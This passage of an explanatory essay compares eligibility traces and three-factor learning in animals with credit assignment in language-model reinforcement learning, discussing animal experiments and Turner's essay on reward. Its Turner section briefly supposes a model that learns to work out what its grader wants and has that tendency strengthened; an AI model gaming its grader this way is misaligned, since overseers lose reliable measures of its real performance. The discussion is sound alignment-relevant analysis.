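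Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in this hidden credit. If three of the eight answers share an opening and only one of them is correct, the opening's total multiplier is 1.29 − 2 × 0.77 ≈ −0.26, so the update makes the start of a correct answer less likely. They object in particular that the multiplier's effect grows with the number of answers that share the opening, and dividing by that number improved average test results in three of four comparisons. But an opening that succeeds one time in three does worse than the group's average of three in eight, so discouraging it is reasonable. Weighting openings by how often they occur is also part of what makes the update follow the gradient of the average reward.

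The experiments used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a single training dataset and answers of at most 4,096 tokens. In longer answers, the shared part may be a much smaller fraction of the text. Once two answers differ by a single token, their later tokens follow different text and no longer have identical scores. If both answers later make the same useful substitution, the theorem does not combine the credit for it, and each copy receives its own answer's multiplier.

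## The two rules in one equation, and what each strengthens on average

Learning with eligibility traces and training with uniform outcome credit are special cases of one rule. Let h_t be the contribution that the event at step t makes at a particular synapse or parameter. A step might be a tenth of a second in a brain or one token in a language model. Leaving out the learning rate, the trace and the weight change are

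e_t = λ e_{t−1} + h_t

Δw = M₁e₁ + M₂e₂ + … + M_T e_T

At each step, the trace decays to λ times its previous value and gains the newest contribution. The total weight change is the sum over all steps of the third factor times the trace. If a synapse's trace has time constant τ and each step lasts Δt, then λ = exp(−Δt/τ), so with τ = 1 s the trace decays by about 10% every tenth of a second.

If the only signal comes right after the last event, every earlier M is zero and the sum becomes

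Δw = M_T (h_T + λ h_{T−1} + λ² h_{T−2} + …)

An event k steps back from the last one has weight λ^k. With λ = 0.9, the weight is 35% at ten steps back and 0.003% at 100. With λ = 1, the eligibility trace never fades, so every event has the same weight. If h is also the score and M_T, the single signal at the end, is the reward minus a baseline, the result is uniform outcome credit, as derived in the previous section.

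*Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (Mou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPO without clipping has the same form, with a signal at every token. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of a final answer.) The third factor at each token is the critic's prediction error, and the trace is a decaying sum of scores. In the four-step solution of the previous section, the errors were 0.3 at the useful substitution and 0.3 at the final answer. With λ = 0.5, the opening restatement has a weight in the trace of 0.5 at the first error and 0.125 at the second. Its credit is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 0.19, the same as before.

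The equation does not specify when the signal arrives, what h records, or how credit reaches the right weights. Brains and language models differ in all three.

### When the signal arrives

GRPO delivers one signal per answer, whereas dopamine neurons can fire several times between an action and its reward, so an action can be reinforced even if its trace fades long before the reward arrives. Suppose a rat presses a lever, a light comes on one second later, and food arrives nine seconds after that. With a time constant of 1 s, only 0.005% of the trace from the press remains when the food comes. Once the light reliably predicts the food, the dopamine burst comes when the light turns on, while 37% of the trace remains.

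That move takes repeated trials. The signal here is a temporal-difference error, which compares successive predictions of reward, as the error from PPO's critic does. If λ = 0, the prediction moves back only one step per rewarded trial, so an event ten steps before the reward gets no credit until the tenth rewarded trial. A longer trace speeds this up by giving earlier events some credit from the first rewarded trial.

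Once the predictions are good, a single trial usually moves the weights in the right direction. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* contrasts this with rules that rely on how activity and reward vary together, which typically need thousands of trials. The faster method requires the presynaptic neurons to already represent the animal's situation in a useful way.

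In their simulations of action selection, Sosis and Rubin bridge the delay differently, by assuming that the cortex keeps the chosen action's neurons active until the reward arrives. This activity renews the trace, which would otherwise almost disappear if the reward took much longer than the trace's time constant. The original cue may not last long enough to do this. For example, a rat no longer sees a junction in a maze once it has turned. The sustained activity could also provide the depolarisation that striatal synapses seem to need when dopamine arrives. But it helps only if the neurons that stay active are those for the action that earned the reward.

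### What the trace records

The simplest Hebbian trace records that two neurons were active together. A score records how far the outcome departed from what the policy made likely. For the simple unit from Williams's rule, the two contributions are

Hebbian: h = y × x

Score: h = (y − p) × x

where x is the input, y is the output and p is the probability of an output of 1. If x = 1 and p = 0.2, the Hebbian contribution averages 0.2, while the score averages zero.

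A synapse could in principle compute a score. Theorists derived a family of rules called R-max by applying the policy gradient to model neurons that spike at random, with a probability that depends on their voltage. The trace in these rules is the number of coincidences between input and spikes, minus the number expected from the neuron's voltage. A synapse should therefore receive a negative contribution to its trace when input raises the neuron's voltage but the neuron stays silent.

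Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, point to some supporting evidence from experiments. Weakening increases with postsynaptic voltage below the spike threshold, and strengthening dominates at voltages typical of spiking. This is roughly the right pattern, but a score requires the two effects to cancel exactly for every natural stimulus, and it is unclear whether they do.

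The rule in Izhikevich's simulation, which Frémaux and colleagues call R-STDP, has a Hebbian trace. This trace can also be negative, but its sign depends on the order of the spikes. The trace does not subtract the firing expected from the input, so its average depends on the input pattern and is generally not zero.

### How credit finds the right weights

In a language model, backpropagation computes each token's score at every parameter. The backward pass runs through the model's processing of earlier text, so an update can change how the model processes token 20 to make token 500 more likely. But the backward pass doesn't run through the random draw that picked token 20, so only the reward, over many answers, can show whether token 20 was a good choice.

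With a local mark and a broadcast signal, a synapse can only estimate its effect on the reward through correlation. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary their activity at random and contribute equally to the reward. In the correlation between one neuron's activity and the reward, the other 999 act as noise. On one trial this noise is about √999 ≈ 32 times as large as the signal, so it takes an average over about 1,000 trials to make the two the same size. Language-model training avoids this source of noise because its randomness lies in the choice of tokens, and backpropagation computes gradients for billions of parameters without adding any more.

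This makes broadcast learning slow, but it can still work. In *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008) mathematically analysed a global reward signal combined with local traces. They concluded that this combination can find which synapses to change, even in difficult cases, and that the neurons' spontaneous variability provides the necessary exploration.

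Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, worked out how much of backpropagation's answer a synapse could compute for itself. In a recurrent network, where activity loops back through the same neurons, ordinary backpropagation has to store the network's whole history and then run backwards through it. Bellec and colleagues proved that the gradient of the error E can also take the form

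dE/dW_ji = L_j¹ e_ji¹ + L_j² e_ji² + …

where W_ji is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and the superscripts count time steps. This is the common equation with a separate signal for each neuron and the opposite sign, since the aim is to reduce an error. The trace e_ji shows how the weight affected neuron j through that neuron's own internal state, and the synapse can update it as time passes. The learning signal L_j shows how the neuron's spike affects the error.

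The formula is exact, but computing the ideal learning signal would require knowing the future, because a spike now may change the error later by making other neurons fire. The practical method, e-prop, leaves out these indirect effects and uses only the current error. It can still credit an earlier input for a later error when the input's effect lasts within a single neuron. For example, some neurons become harder to fire after a spike and recover slowly, so an early input can still affect their response when the error arrives.

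Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a simulated version of a rodent task. The animal passes visual cues on its left and right, then must turn towards the side that had more. The cues came in the first 1.05 s of a 2.25 s trial, and the learning signals were zero until the last 0.15 s. Networks with slowly recovering neurons learned the task with e-prop, though somewhat more slowly than with full backpropagation.

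When Bellec and colleagues placed extra layers of neurons between the recurrent network and its output, full backpropagation still learned the task, while the version of e-prop whose feedback weights matched the output weights failed. The eligibility traces in the neurons that had received the cues were no longer enough to assign credit, because those neurons now influenced the output only through other neurons.

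For learning from rewards, e-prop multiplies a global prediction error by both the trace and a neuron-specific signal. A network trained this way reached competitive scores in the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby. Bellec and colleagues argue that multiplying a global error by a trace alone gives much noisier gradient estimates, so their method needs feedback tailored to each neuron. Dopamine signals do differ between groups of neurons, but this falls far short of showing that each neuron gets the right signal.

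Songbirds may have a different solution. A zebra finch learns its song by trial and error, partly through Area X, which, like the striatum, is part of the basal ganglia. Area X receives axons, the outgoing fibres of neurons, from two other brain areas. Those from HVC signal the current moment in the song, and those from LMAN signal the random variations the bird is trying out. Dopamine signals whether the song went better than expected.

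In Fee and Goldberg's theory, a timing synapse becomes eligible when a variation signal reaches the same neuron at nearly the same moment. If dopamine follows, the synapse strengthens, and the neuron later promotes that variation at that point in the song. Learning changes the timing synapses, while the variation synapses signal what the bird just tried. The theory predicts that timing axons mostly end on spines, which can hold a local eligibility mark, and that variation axons mostly end on the shaft of the dendrite, from which a voltage change can spread to many spines.

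Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, checked this by reconstructing the wiring of Area X from electron microscope images of two adult males. In the larger dataset, 79% of the timing input, measured by synaptic area, was on spines and 18% was on shafts. For the variation input, the figures were 47% and 50%. Results from the other bird were similar. The difference is clear but only a matter of degree, since nearly half of the variation input is also on spines.

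Kornfeld and colleagues then simulated one reconstructed neuron in detail. A variation input on the shaft, arriving about 15 ms after a timing input, let enough calcium into nearby spines to set the trace. A single variation input on a spine did not, and the simulated circuit failed to learn. Matching the effect of one shaft input took at least four inputs on spines.

The wiring fits a prediction the theory made in advance, which is good evidence for this division of roles. It is weaker evidence for the learning rule, because images of preserved tissue cannot show a trace or a change in synaptic strength. The simulation shows that the wiring would suit the rule if the birds use that rule. The proposed trace is a plain coincidence of timing and variation, so its average is positive, and it therefore matters that dopamine in the model signals a prediction error rather than the raw quality of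 the song.

### The average update

When one signal arrives at the end of each trial, the average weight change is

average of M × e = Cov(M, e) + (average M) × (average e)

The covariance, Cov(M, e), is the part of the update that depends on which activity goes with success, and it is positive if the trace tends to be larger than usual on trials when the signal is larger than usual. If the average signal is positive, the other term, the product of the averages, strengthens whatever usually leaves a positive trace, whether or not it helped. If M is the same on every trial, the covariance is zero and only the product of the averages remains, which is ordinary Hebbian learning.

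With a score, the unwanted term vanishes whatever the signal, because the score averages zero. A Hebbian trace generally has a nonzero average, so the term vanishes only if the signal averages zero. Subtracting the expected reward from the reward gives such a signal.

Izhikevich's simulation is an exception that the equation also explains. The signal was always positive and the average trace was slightly negative, so the product term slowly weakened all the synapses. The covariance was large enough to outweigh this drift only at the chosen synapse. This suited the task, which was to strengthen one synapse and suppress all the others.

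Frémaux and colleagues tested how much the product term matters in more general learning. Five simulated neurons received the same one-second pattern of input spikes on every trial and had to produce particular spike patterns in response. At the end of each trial, every synapse received the same signal, based on how closely the five responses matched their targets on average. When this signal averaged zero, both R-max and R-STDP learned the task.

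The experimenters then added a constant to the signal. For R-STDP, a constant of about 25% of the signal's standard deviation was enough to prevent learning. With a negative constant of 40%, performance was worse after training than before. A positive constant made the neurons fire too early, as STDP without reward does when a pattern repeats, and a negative one made them fire too late.

R-max also did worse as the constant grew, but because its updates became noisier. With a much lower learning rate and 80,000 trials instead of 5,000, the noise averaged out and R-max recovered. R-STDP did not, because its updates pointed the wrong way on average, which more trials can't correct.

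The decay of the trace harmed learning much less. Its time constant was half a second, so activity at the start of a trial counted only 14% as much as activity at the end. Both rules still learned the patterns, and Frémaux and colleagues saw no obvious bias towards the end of the trial.

Subtracting one overall average is not enough when an animal has several things to learn. Suppose stimulus A currently earns 0.5 on average and stimulus B earns 0.7, and they appear equally often. Subtracting the overall average of 0.6 leaves a signal that averages −0.1 after A and +0.1 after B. The product term then pushes the responses to A and B in opposite directions, which can widen the gap between their rewards and increase the error further. In a simulation with two patterns, R-STDP improved for about 4,000 trials while the patterns' rewards happened to stay close, but then a small gap opened and performance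 fell back to its starting level.

With a separate average for each stimulus, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. In a task with two movements, practising one at a time in blocks of 500 trials also worked, because the overall average had time to adjust to the current movement. People also find it harder to learn several tasks at once, although interference between the tasks could explain that too.

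GRPO has such a baseline, since it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Because GRPO uses scores, its average direction would be right even without separate baselines, which reduce the noise, as they did for R-max. Language models thus have two protections against the product term, while a brain with Hebbian traces would depend entirely on accurate predictions of reward.

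R-STDP needs those predictions before it can work properly, so it cannot learn them itself. Frémaux and colleagues consider this a serious argument against R-STDP as a model of the brain. Temporal-difference learning could supply the predictions, since it uses systematic errors to carry information about reward back in time. R-STDP can only start to learn properly once those errors have disappeared, which is when temporal-difference learning has finished.

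If the brain solves the problem by balancing its signal, spike pairings should cause no change at resting levels of dopamine in areas that learn from reward. The evidence from slices is mixed. Without a pulse of dopamine, pairing did not enlarge spines in Yagishita's experiment, but it weakened synapses in Shindou's. The weakening doesn't necessarily refute the prediction, because a slice may contain less dopamine than a living brain at rest, and the weakening could be a response to that unusually low signal.

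### Three choices, one of which matters

A small example shows what each combination of trace and signal strengthens. A learner makes three choices in a row, picking A or B with equal probability each time. The reward is 1 if the first choice is A and 0 if it is B. The other two choices do not affect the reward.

The table gives the average update for option A at each choice, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. A decay of 0.5 per step gives the three choices weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

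| Trace and signal | First choice (the cause) | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no decay, reward − 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0 | 0 ± 0.25 | 0 ± 0.25 |
| Score, decay of 0.5, reward − 0.5 | 0.0625 ± 0 | 0 ± 0.125 | 0 ± 0.25 |
| Hebbian, decay of 0.5, reward − 0.5 | 0.0625 ± 0.06 | 0 ± 0.18 | 0 ± 0.35 |
| Hebbian, decay of 0.5, raw reward | 0.125 ± 0.125 | 0.125 ± 0.22 | 0.25 ± 0.43 |

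With uniform credit, choosing A first gives a score of +0.5 and a signal of +0.5, while choosing B gives −0.5 and −0.5. The product is 0.25 either way, so every trial favours A. At the other choices, the score and the signal agree in sign half the time, so the update is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. An irrelevant choice changes as much as the cause on any single trial. If the odds stayed even, 100 trials would add 25 to the cause, while each irrelevant choice would typically end up within about 2.5 of where it began.

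Decay shrinks the update at the cause to a quarter of its size without changing its direction. After 100 trials the cause has gained 6.25, compared with typical fluctuations of 1.25 at the second choice and 2.5 at the third. The cause's total takes 16 trials to equal the typical fluctuation at the third choice, compared with one trial without decay. If the third choice had been the cause, decay would have helped, because the cause would gain 0.25 per trial, the same as without decay, while the noise at the first and second choices would fall to 0.06 and 0.125.

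Decay thus affects how quickly a learner finds the cause, while the product term affects whether the average update points to the cause. With a Hebbian trace and raw reward, the last irrelevant event gains twice as much as the cause. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.5 removes this bias. The average updates are then the same as for decaying scores, but the individual updates are noisier.

Even the raw-reward rule does not directly create a preference at the irrelevant choices. At the third choice, A and B each gain 0.25 on average, because the learner picks them equally often and reward follows each equally often. At the first choice, A gains 0.125 on average and B gains nothing. If behaviour depends on the difference between the options, only behaviour at the first choice shifts on average.

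A preference at the third choice has to start by chance, but the rule then amplifies it. If luck raises the probability of A to 0.6, A gains 0.30 per trial on average and B gains 0.20. This difference of 0.10 makes A still more likely, and it is nearly as large as the 0.125 at the cause. It doubles once the learner has mastered the first choice and nearly every trial brings a reward. This could be one source of the "superstitious" habits reported in some animal experiments. If the rule uses scores or subtracts the expected reward, preferences still arise by chance, but the average update does not amplify them.

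The equal gains also depend on both options leaving a trace. If the alternative to grooming is doing nothing, and doing nothing leaves no trace, then only grooming gains. Under a raw-reward rule, grooming would then become more common even without a lucky start.

### Events that accompany the cause

In the example, the irrelevant choices were independent of the first one, but real events are often correlated. Suppose instead that the learner repeats its first choice at the third step 90% of the time. The reward still depends only on the first choice, but choosing A at the third step now usually precedes a reward.

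Subtracting the expected reward no longer protects a Hebbian trace. Take a synapse that promotes A at the third step and whose presynaptic neuron is active on every trial. Its average update is now

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.20

which is more than three times the 0.0625 that the cause receives. The covariance itself is misleading here, because the synapse's activity really does go with success, even though it does nothing to bring success about.

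A score accounts for the habit. After a first choice of A, the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 at the third step, so choosing A again contributes only +0.1, while the rare switch to B contributes −0.9. These contributions average to zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). The same is true after a first choice of B, so the third choice gets no credit on average.

The average update reflects an event's influence on the reward because tokens are sampled. Given everything before it, each token is drawn at random, as in a randomised experiment. If the draw has no effect on the reward, its score cannot covary with the reward. A phrase that a model habitually writes after choosing a good method therefore earns no credit of its own on average if it does not affect the reward, even though it appears mostly in correct answers.

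This protection is limited because tokens share parameters, so an update that favours the good method may also change the probability of the phrase. It also depends on scores averaging zero, which they do only over the current policy's own choices. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on the same batch of answers, and the policy has changed by the later updates. Multiplying each score by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, as in the formula of Mou and colleagues, restores the zero average. Clipping then leaves some tokens out, so the average is no longer exactly zero.

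### Turner's claim about what reward does

The equation bears on Alex Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained on rewards should not be assumed to end up wanting reward. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner thinks reward is better understood by its effect on the agent, which he describes as chiseling "cognitive grooves". If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising and grabbing trash, but does not particularly tend to make it want the button pressed.

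The form of the update supports part of this. Reward enters only through M, a number that scales the trace, and the trace contains only the system's own activity. A program that checks every step of a proof and one that checks only the last line produce exactly the same updates if they give the same marks to all the sampled answers. Nothing in the calculation represents the reward program as something to pursue.

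Covariance supports a related point in the essay. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training it to get reward equally trains it to reach red objects. The training signal cannot separate reward, goal and red object because they vary together perfectly. When they no longer vary together, what the agent pursues depends on something else, such as what is easiest for the network to learn.

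The equation does not support the stronger claim that reward strengthens the computations behind an action. Turner originally made a similar claim in an essay, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In a November 2022 correction, Turner wrote that this is not true in general. In the revised version, Turner says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

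One of Williams's units shows why the correction was needed. Suppose two of its inputs are active, one with a weight of 2 and the other with a weight of 0. The unit outputs 1 with probability 0.88, entirely because of the first input. If it outputs 1 and is rewarded, both weights have a score of 0.12 and grow by the same amount. The second connection will therefore affect later outputs, although it had no effect on the rewarded one. A score measures what would make the action more likely, which can differ from what produced it. When the signal is negative, the update raises the probability of alternatives the system did not try.

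Turner's main example also describes credit assignment as more selective than it is in the equation. Someone eats pizza with friends, and credit assignment "identifies which thoughts and decisions were responsible" for the reward. Under uniform credit, a single evening would give every decision the same multiplier, including irrelevant ones such as which sock to put on first. It would take many evenings for the updates to irrelevant decisions to cancel out and leave the responsible ones strengthened.

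The equation also does not determine whether a trained system will come to pursue reward. That depends on which computations the model brings to training and which of them affect its scores. When outputs are scored, the average update favours whatever raises the expected reward. If a model already tries to work out what the grader wants, and this earns higher scores, training will strengthen that tendency like any other useful one. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before their reward training begins. Turner's essay acknowledges that pretraining changes the computations an agent starts with, but does not analyse the effect.

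## What animals learn when recent actions get most of the credit

If eligibility traces fade within seconds, the first reward an animal earns should strengthen whatever it did just before, including actions unrelated to the reward. Later rewards should then distinguish the action that caused them from others that happened around the same time. *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) combined the two things needed to observe this process, a record of everything the animal did and control over the timing of dopamine release.

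### From 34 movements to one

Tang and colleagues fixed a small wireless motion sensor to each mouse's head and let the mouse roam an empty box. Software cut the recording into 0.3 s pieces, described each piece by the mouse's posture, turning and acceleration, and grouped similar pieces together. Each group counted as one movement, and each mouse had about 34 movements. They differed, for example, in whether the head was up or down and which way the body turned.

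The experimenters chose one movement as the target. Whenever the software recognised it, a laser activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for 0.6 s, after a processing delay of 35 to 55 ms. The resulting burst of dopamine was similar to the one sugar water produces in a hungry mouse. There was no lever, food or cue, and the movement triggered the laser anywhere in the box.

Within 10 to 15 bursts, the mice were making the target movement more often, along with movements that resembled it and movements that tended to come just before it. The least similar movements became rarer. Over three daily sessions, the mice narrowed their behaviour to the target, and many moderately similar movements became more common at first and then declined. None of this happened in ten control mice whose dopamine neurons did not respond to the laser.

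The software misclassified another movement as the target only about once in 98,000 bursts, so the similar movements became more frequent even though they almost never triggered dopamine themselves. Similar movements activate overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum, and Tang and colleagues suggest that dopamine released after one movement also strengthens part of the activity behind the others. This would be an error in structural credit, which could happen even if the dopamine arrived instantly.

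One analysis isolated the effect of timing by using pairs of successive movements that had tended, before training, to occur at a particular moment relative to the target. Pairs that usually occurred during the burst or in the 1.2 s before it became more common early on, while pairs that usually came after it did not. An eligibility trace predicts this asymmetry. But timing explained less than similarity did. Adding timing to similarity helped to predict which movements would decline, but not which would become more common.

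Tang and colleagues leave open why the wrongly strengthened movements declined again. Part of the reason is that a minute holds only 200 pieces of 0.3 s, so as the target takes up more of them, fewer remain for other movements. Another possible reason is that dopamine dips when a near miss fails to bring the expected burst, but the published dopamine recordings were made with random bursts and sugar water, not during training. The mice also had sources of dopamine other than the laser. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues found in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) that dopamine in the striatum rises and falls with a mouse's spontaneous movements even without a task, cue or reward.

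### Two movements in the right order

In a second experiment, 15 new mice received dopamine only when they made one target movement and later a second one. Any amount of time and any other actions could come between the two. Tang and colleagues chose pairs that each mouse normally made 2 to 10 s apart.

Both movements were necessary, so uniform credit would have strengthened them equally. A trace with a time constant of 1 s would have strengthened the later one more. If the first movement came 2 s before the dopamine, 14% of its trace would remain, and if it came 8 s before, only 0.03% would.

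The mice learned more as they would with a fading trace. Those whose two movements normally came close together learned the sequence faster, and not just because they had received more bursts. In the seven slowest of the 14 successful learners, the movement nearest the dopamine became precise first. The earlier movement became precise only once it regularly occurred within a few seconds of the burst. These mice often improved suddenly, in a session when the typical gap fell below 2 to 4 s.

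The slow learners therefore did not need a trace that could span the original gap. As they concentrated on the second movement and the actions around it, the first movement more often occurred close enough to the dopamine release that dopamine could strengthen it too. The one mouse that failed still had a long gap between the movements after ten sessions. It learned the sequence later, after learning each movement separately.

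### The synaptic window in behaviour

Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022) measured the time limit more directly in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*. They held a thirsty mouse's head still, played a half-second tone and delivered a drop of sugar water to its mouth regardless of what it did. Over 180 pairings, mice learned to lick at the tone if the water came 0, 0.5 or 1 s after the tone began. They did not learn if the water came before the tone or 2 s after it began. If the delay is counted from the end of the tone, to match the slice experiments, mice learned at 0.5 s but not at 1.5 s.

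The learning depended on some of the same chemistry as in Yagishita's slices of the nucleus accumbens. Inhibiting CaMKII or blocking D1 dopamine receptors in that region prevented the learning, whereas inhibiting CaMKII in the prefrontal cortex did not. The experimenters then replaced the tone with light that directly activated fibres entering the nucleus accumbens, and found the same time window. The limit therefore does not come from the time the brain takes to process a sound.

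The success at 1 s is well supported, with 11 mice for the tone and 10 for the light. The failure at 2 s comes from seven and five mice, respectively, so a weak effect could have been missed. The result for water that arrived just as the tone began, which comes from five mice, is also less certain than its reported P of 0.043 suggests. With five animals, an exact version of that test cannot give a value below 0.0625.

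It is also unclear how the three-factor rule would apply here. The rule requires the receiving neuron to fire along with its input, but the mice lick when the water arrives, up to a second after the tone begins. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the mice may already have been licking during some of the tones, or that the tone produced local spikes in the dendrites. The match in timing is good evidence that the synaptic window limits this kind of learning, but it does not show which activity sets the trace.

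### Rewards that come tens of seconds late

Animals can also learn from rewards that come much later. The delay-of-reinforcement gradient describes how a reward's effect on learning shrinks as the delay after the response grows. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, put its half-life at tens of seconds for natural rewards without added cues. With a half-life of 20 s, a reward that comes 10 s late has 71% of the effect of an immediate one, whereas a trace with a time constant of 1 s has decayed almost to zero by then.

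Tripp and Wickens explain the gap by saying that the dopamine burst moves to cues that predict the reward, like the light between lever press and food in the previous section. Even when the experimenter provides no light or sound, cues may remain, because the animal's own response or the delay itself can come to predict the reward.

When the reward was direct stimulation of dopamine neurons, which removes such cues, a one-second delay was enough to weaken learning. Tripp and Wickens also point to a rat strain originally bred for high blood pressure. These rats are less drawn to cues that predict reward, and delay reduces their learning more than in other strains. That would make sense if their dopamine response moved to cues less completely, but the strain differs from others in many ways.

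Yamaguchi and colleagues mention two other possible ways to bridge the delay. Sustained activity might keep renewing the trace, as in Sosis and Rubin's simulations, or the longer traces in the cortex and hippocampus might help. Several of these mechanisms could operate together. A cue can bridge a delay only after it has become a reliable predictor, while sustained activity or a longer trace could work from the first reward.

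### One reward and two earlier choices

People can learn about an earlier choice from a single reward. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (Lehmann, Xu and colleagues, 2019), participants moved through a series of situations by pressing one of two buttons in each, until they reached a goal. A picture, a sound or a position on the screen identified each situation, depending on the group. In the first round, the third press always led to the goal.

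When participants returned in a later round to the situation two steps before the goal, they repeated their earlier choice 85% of the time. In a control experiment with no reward between the two visits, people repeated it only 56% of the time, not significantly different from chance. A rule that passes the effect of reward back only one step per round would leave the repeat rate at 50%.

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a fading trace to the choices and estimated a time constant of about 10 s, several times longer than the window in the striatum. The data do not show that the credit fades, however, because a version of Williams's REINFORCE that keeps a trace of every choice in a round without decay fitted about as well as the models with decaying traces. Slow decay and no decay are hard to distinguish with so few choices in a round. People may also use working memory in such a task, so the 10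 s need not describe a synapse.

The experiment also shows how readily people credit choices that made no difference. In the first round, the program led participants to the goal whichever buttons they pressed, and it made their original choices the correct ones only afterwards. If the buttons had continued to have no effect, the same 85% would have looked like superstition.

### Skinner's pigeons

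In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described what hungry pigeons did when food never depended on their behaviour. A clock presented a food hopper for 5 seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

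Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it had happened to be doing when the food appeared. This made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. The raw-reward rule in the previous section produces the same feedback loop.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Food came every 12 s or at irregular intervals that averaged about 8 s. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening until the food came.

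Some of Skinner's "superstitions" may have been activities of the first kind, which chance rewards cannot easily explain because they rarely occurred just before food. Chance rewards also do not explain how the pecking began. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. One of them hardly did anything else at first, but after seven sessions of 64 feedings each, it abruptly switched to pecking, which it had not done in any earlier session. A rule that strengthens the most recent act should instead have strengthened the first habit with every feeding.

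Staddon and Simmelhag thought most of the pecking occurred because food makes pigeons peck, so the birds came to peck when they expected food. They also described an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969) in which pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even though each peck cancelled the food that would otherwise have followed. But they did not think their explanation covered every case. One bird, for example, had settled for a time into keeping its head in the food opening before it began pecking.

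The pecking turned out to be less universal than the wider pattern. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, gave four pigeons food every 15 s and saw no pecking at the wall. All four birds soon began to step from side to side, bob their heads and bump against the wall that held the hopper, whereas chance rewards should have produced four different habits. In later experiments, pecking sometimes appeared in particular strains or after long training. With the hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour probably comes from how pigeons naturally search for food.

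The evidence supports part of Skinner's account. Free food does produce repetitive behaviour, and Timberlake and Lucas cite experiments in which animals kept up a response that had once earned food after it stopped making any difference. They also found that real rewards can change a pigeon's behaviour at the wall, within limits. One of Skinner's own birds hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. The hopping returned when free food resumed, but after Skinner extinguished it a second time, the bird started walking instead. Chance rewards may therefore help maintain a habit, or sometimes influence which of its existing tendencies an animal follows. There is much weaker evidence that they can turn any act into a habit.

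Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with dopamine instead of food. After mice had learned a target movement, the laser began to fire at random times, at the same average rate as the mice had been triggering it. The mice were by then making the movement often, so by chance it should often have come just before a burst. They nevertheless made it less often, and recovered it when the bursts again depended on it. Chance pairings were not enough to maintain the habit, at least over an hour.

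### What repetition removes

Numbers from Tang's mice can illustrate how repetition separates a cause from the movements around it. Suppose a mouse makes 33 movements besides the target, equally often and in random order, and each burst gives full credit to the target and to the four movements in the 1.2 s before it.

| | After 15 bursts | After 150 bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Times the target received credit | 15 | 150 |
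| Average for each other movement | 1.8 | 18 |
| Luckiest other movement (typical value) | about 5 | about 27 |

On the first burst, the luckiest irrelevant movement gets as much credit as the target. With more training, its total falls to a third of the target's, then to less than a fifth. But the average share of the irrelevant movements stays at 12% however long training goes on. Repetition evens out luck, but removing the remaining share requires something else, such as competition for time or a dopamine signal that falls when an outcome is worse than expected.

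Repetition also works only if the mouse's behaviour varies. If the mouse lowered its head before every target movement, each burst would credit both, and 10,000 bursts would separate them no better than one. The mouse must sometimes make the target movement without lowering its head, or lower its head without making the target movement.

A young zebra finch practising its song has a harder version of this problem because each syllable is short compared with the dopamine signal that follows it, so the signal can overlap with the next syllable. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in Area X while six young males practised. They compared each syllable with the bird's eventual adult version. Dopamine rose when the bird came closer to that version than it had on its last 11 attempts, and fell when it was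 further away. The change came about a quarter of a second after the syllable began.

If a second syllable always follows the first, its presence alone doesn't show whether it led to the dopamine. But the bird sings each syllable slightly differently on every attempt. As long as the variations in the second syllable are independent of how well the bird sang the first, dopamine triggered by the first will sometimes reinforce a higher pitch in the second, for example, and sometimes a lower one. Over thousands of attempts these effects should largely cancel, while dopamine keeps reinforcing the variations that improved the first syllable.

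Comparing each version of the song with recent attempts also helps, because a version that was better than average in the first week may be worse than average a month later, and then it lowers dopamine instead of raising it. Variations can therefore lose the credit they gained early, even though the bird is still aiming for the same song.

Over the next few hundred attempts, the birds' songs tended to change in the direction that had been associated with higher dopamine. This is consistent with the birds learning from dopamine but does not prove it, because Kasdin and colleagues recorded the signal without changing it. They later redid all the analyses because a processing error had affected 15.9% of the audio data, and according to their *Author Correction* the conclusions did not change.

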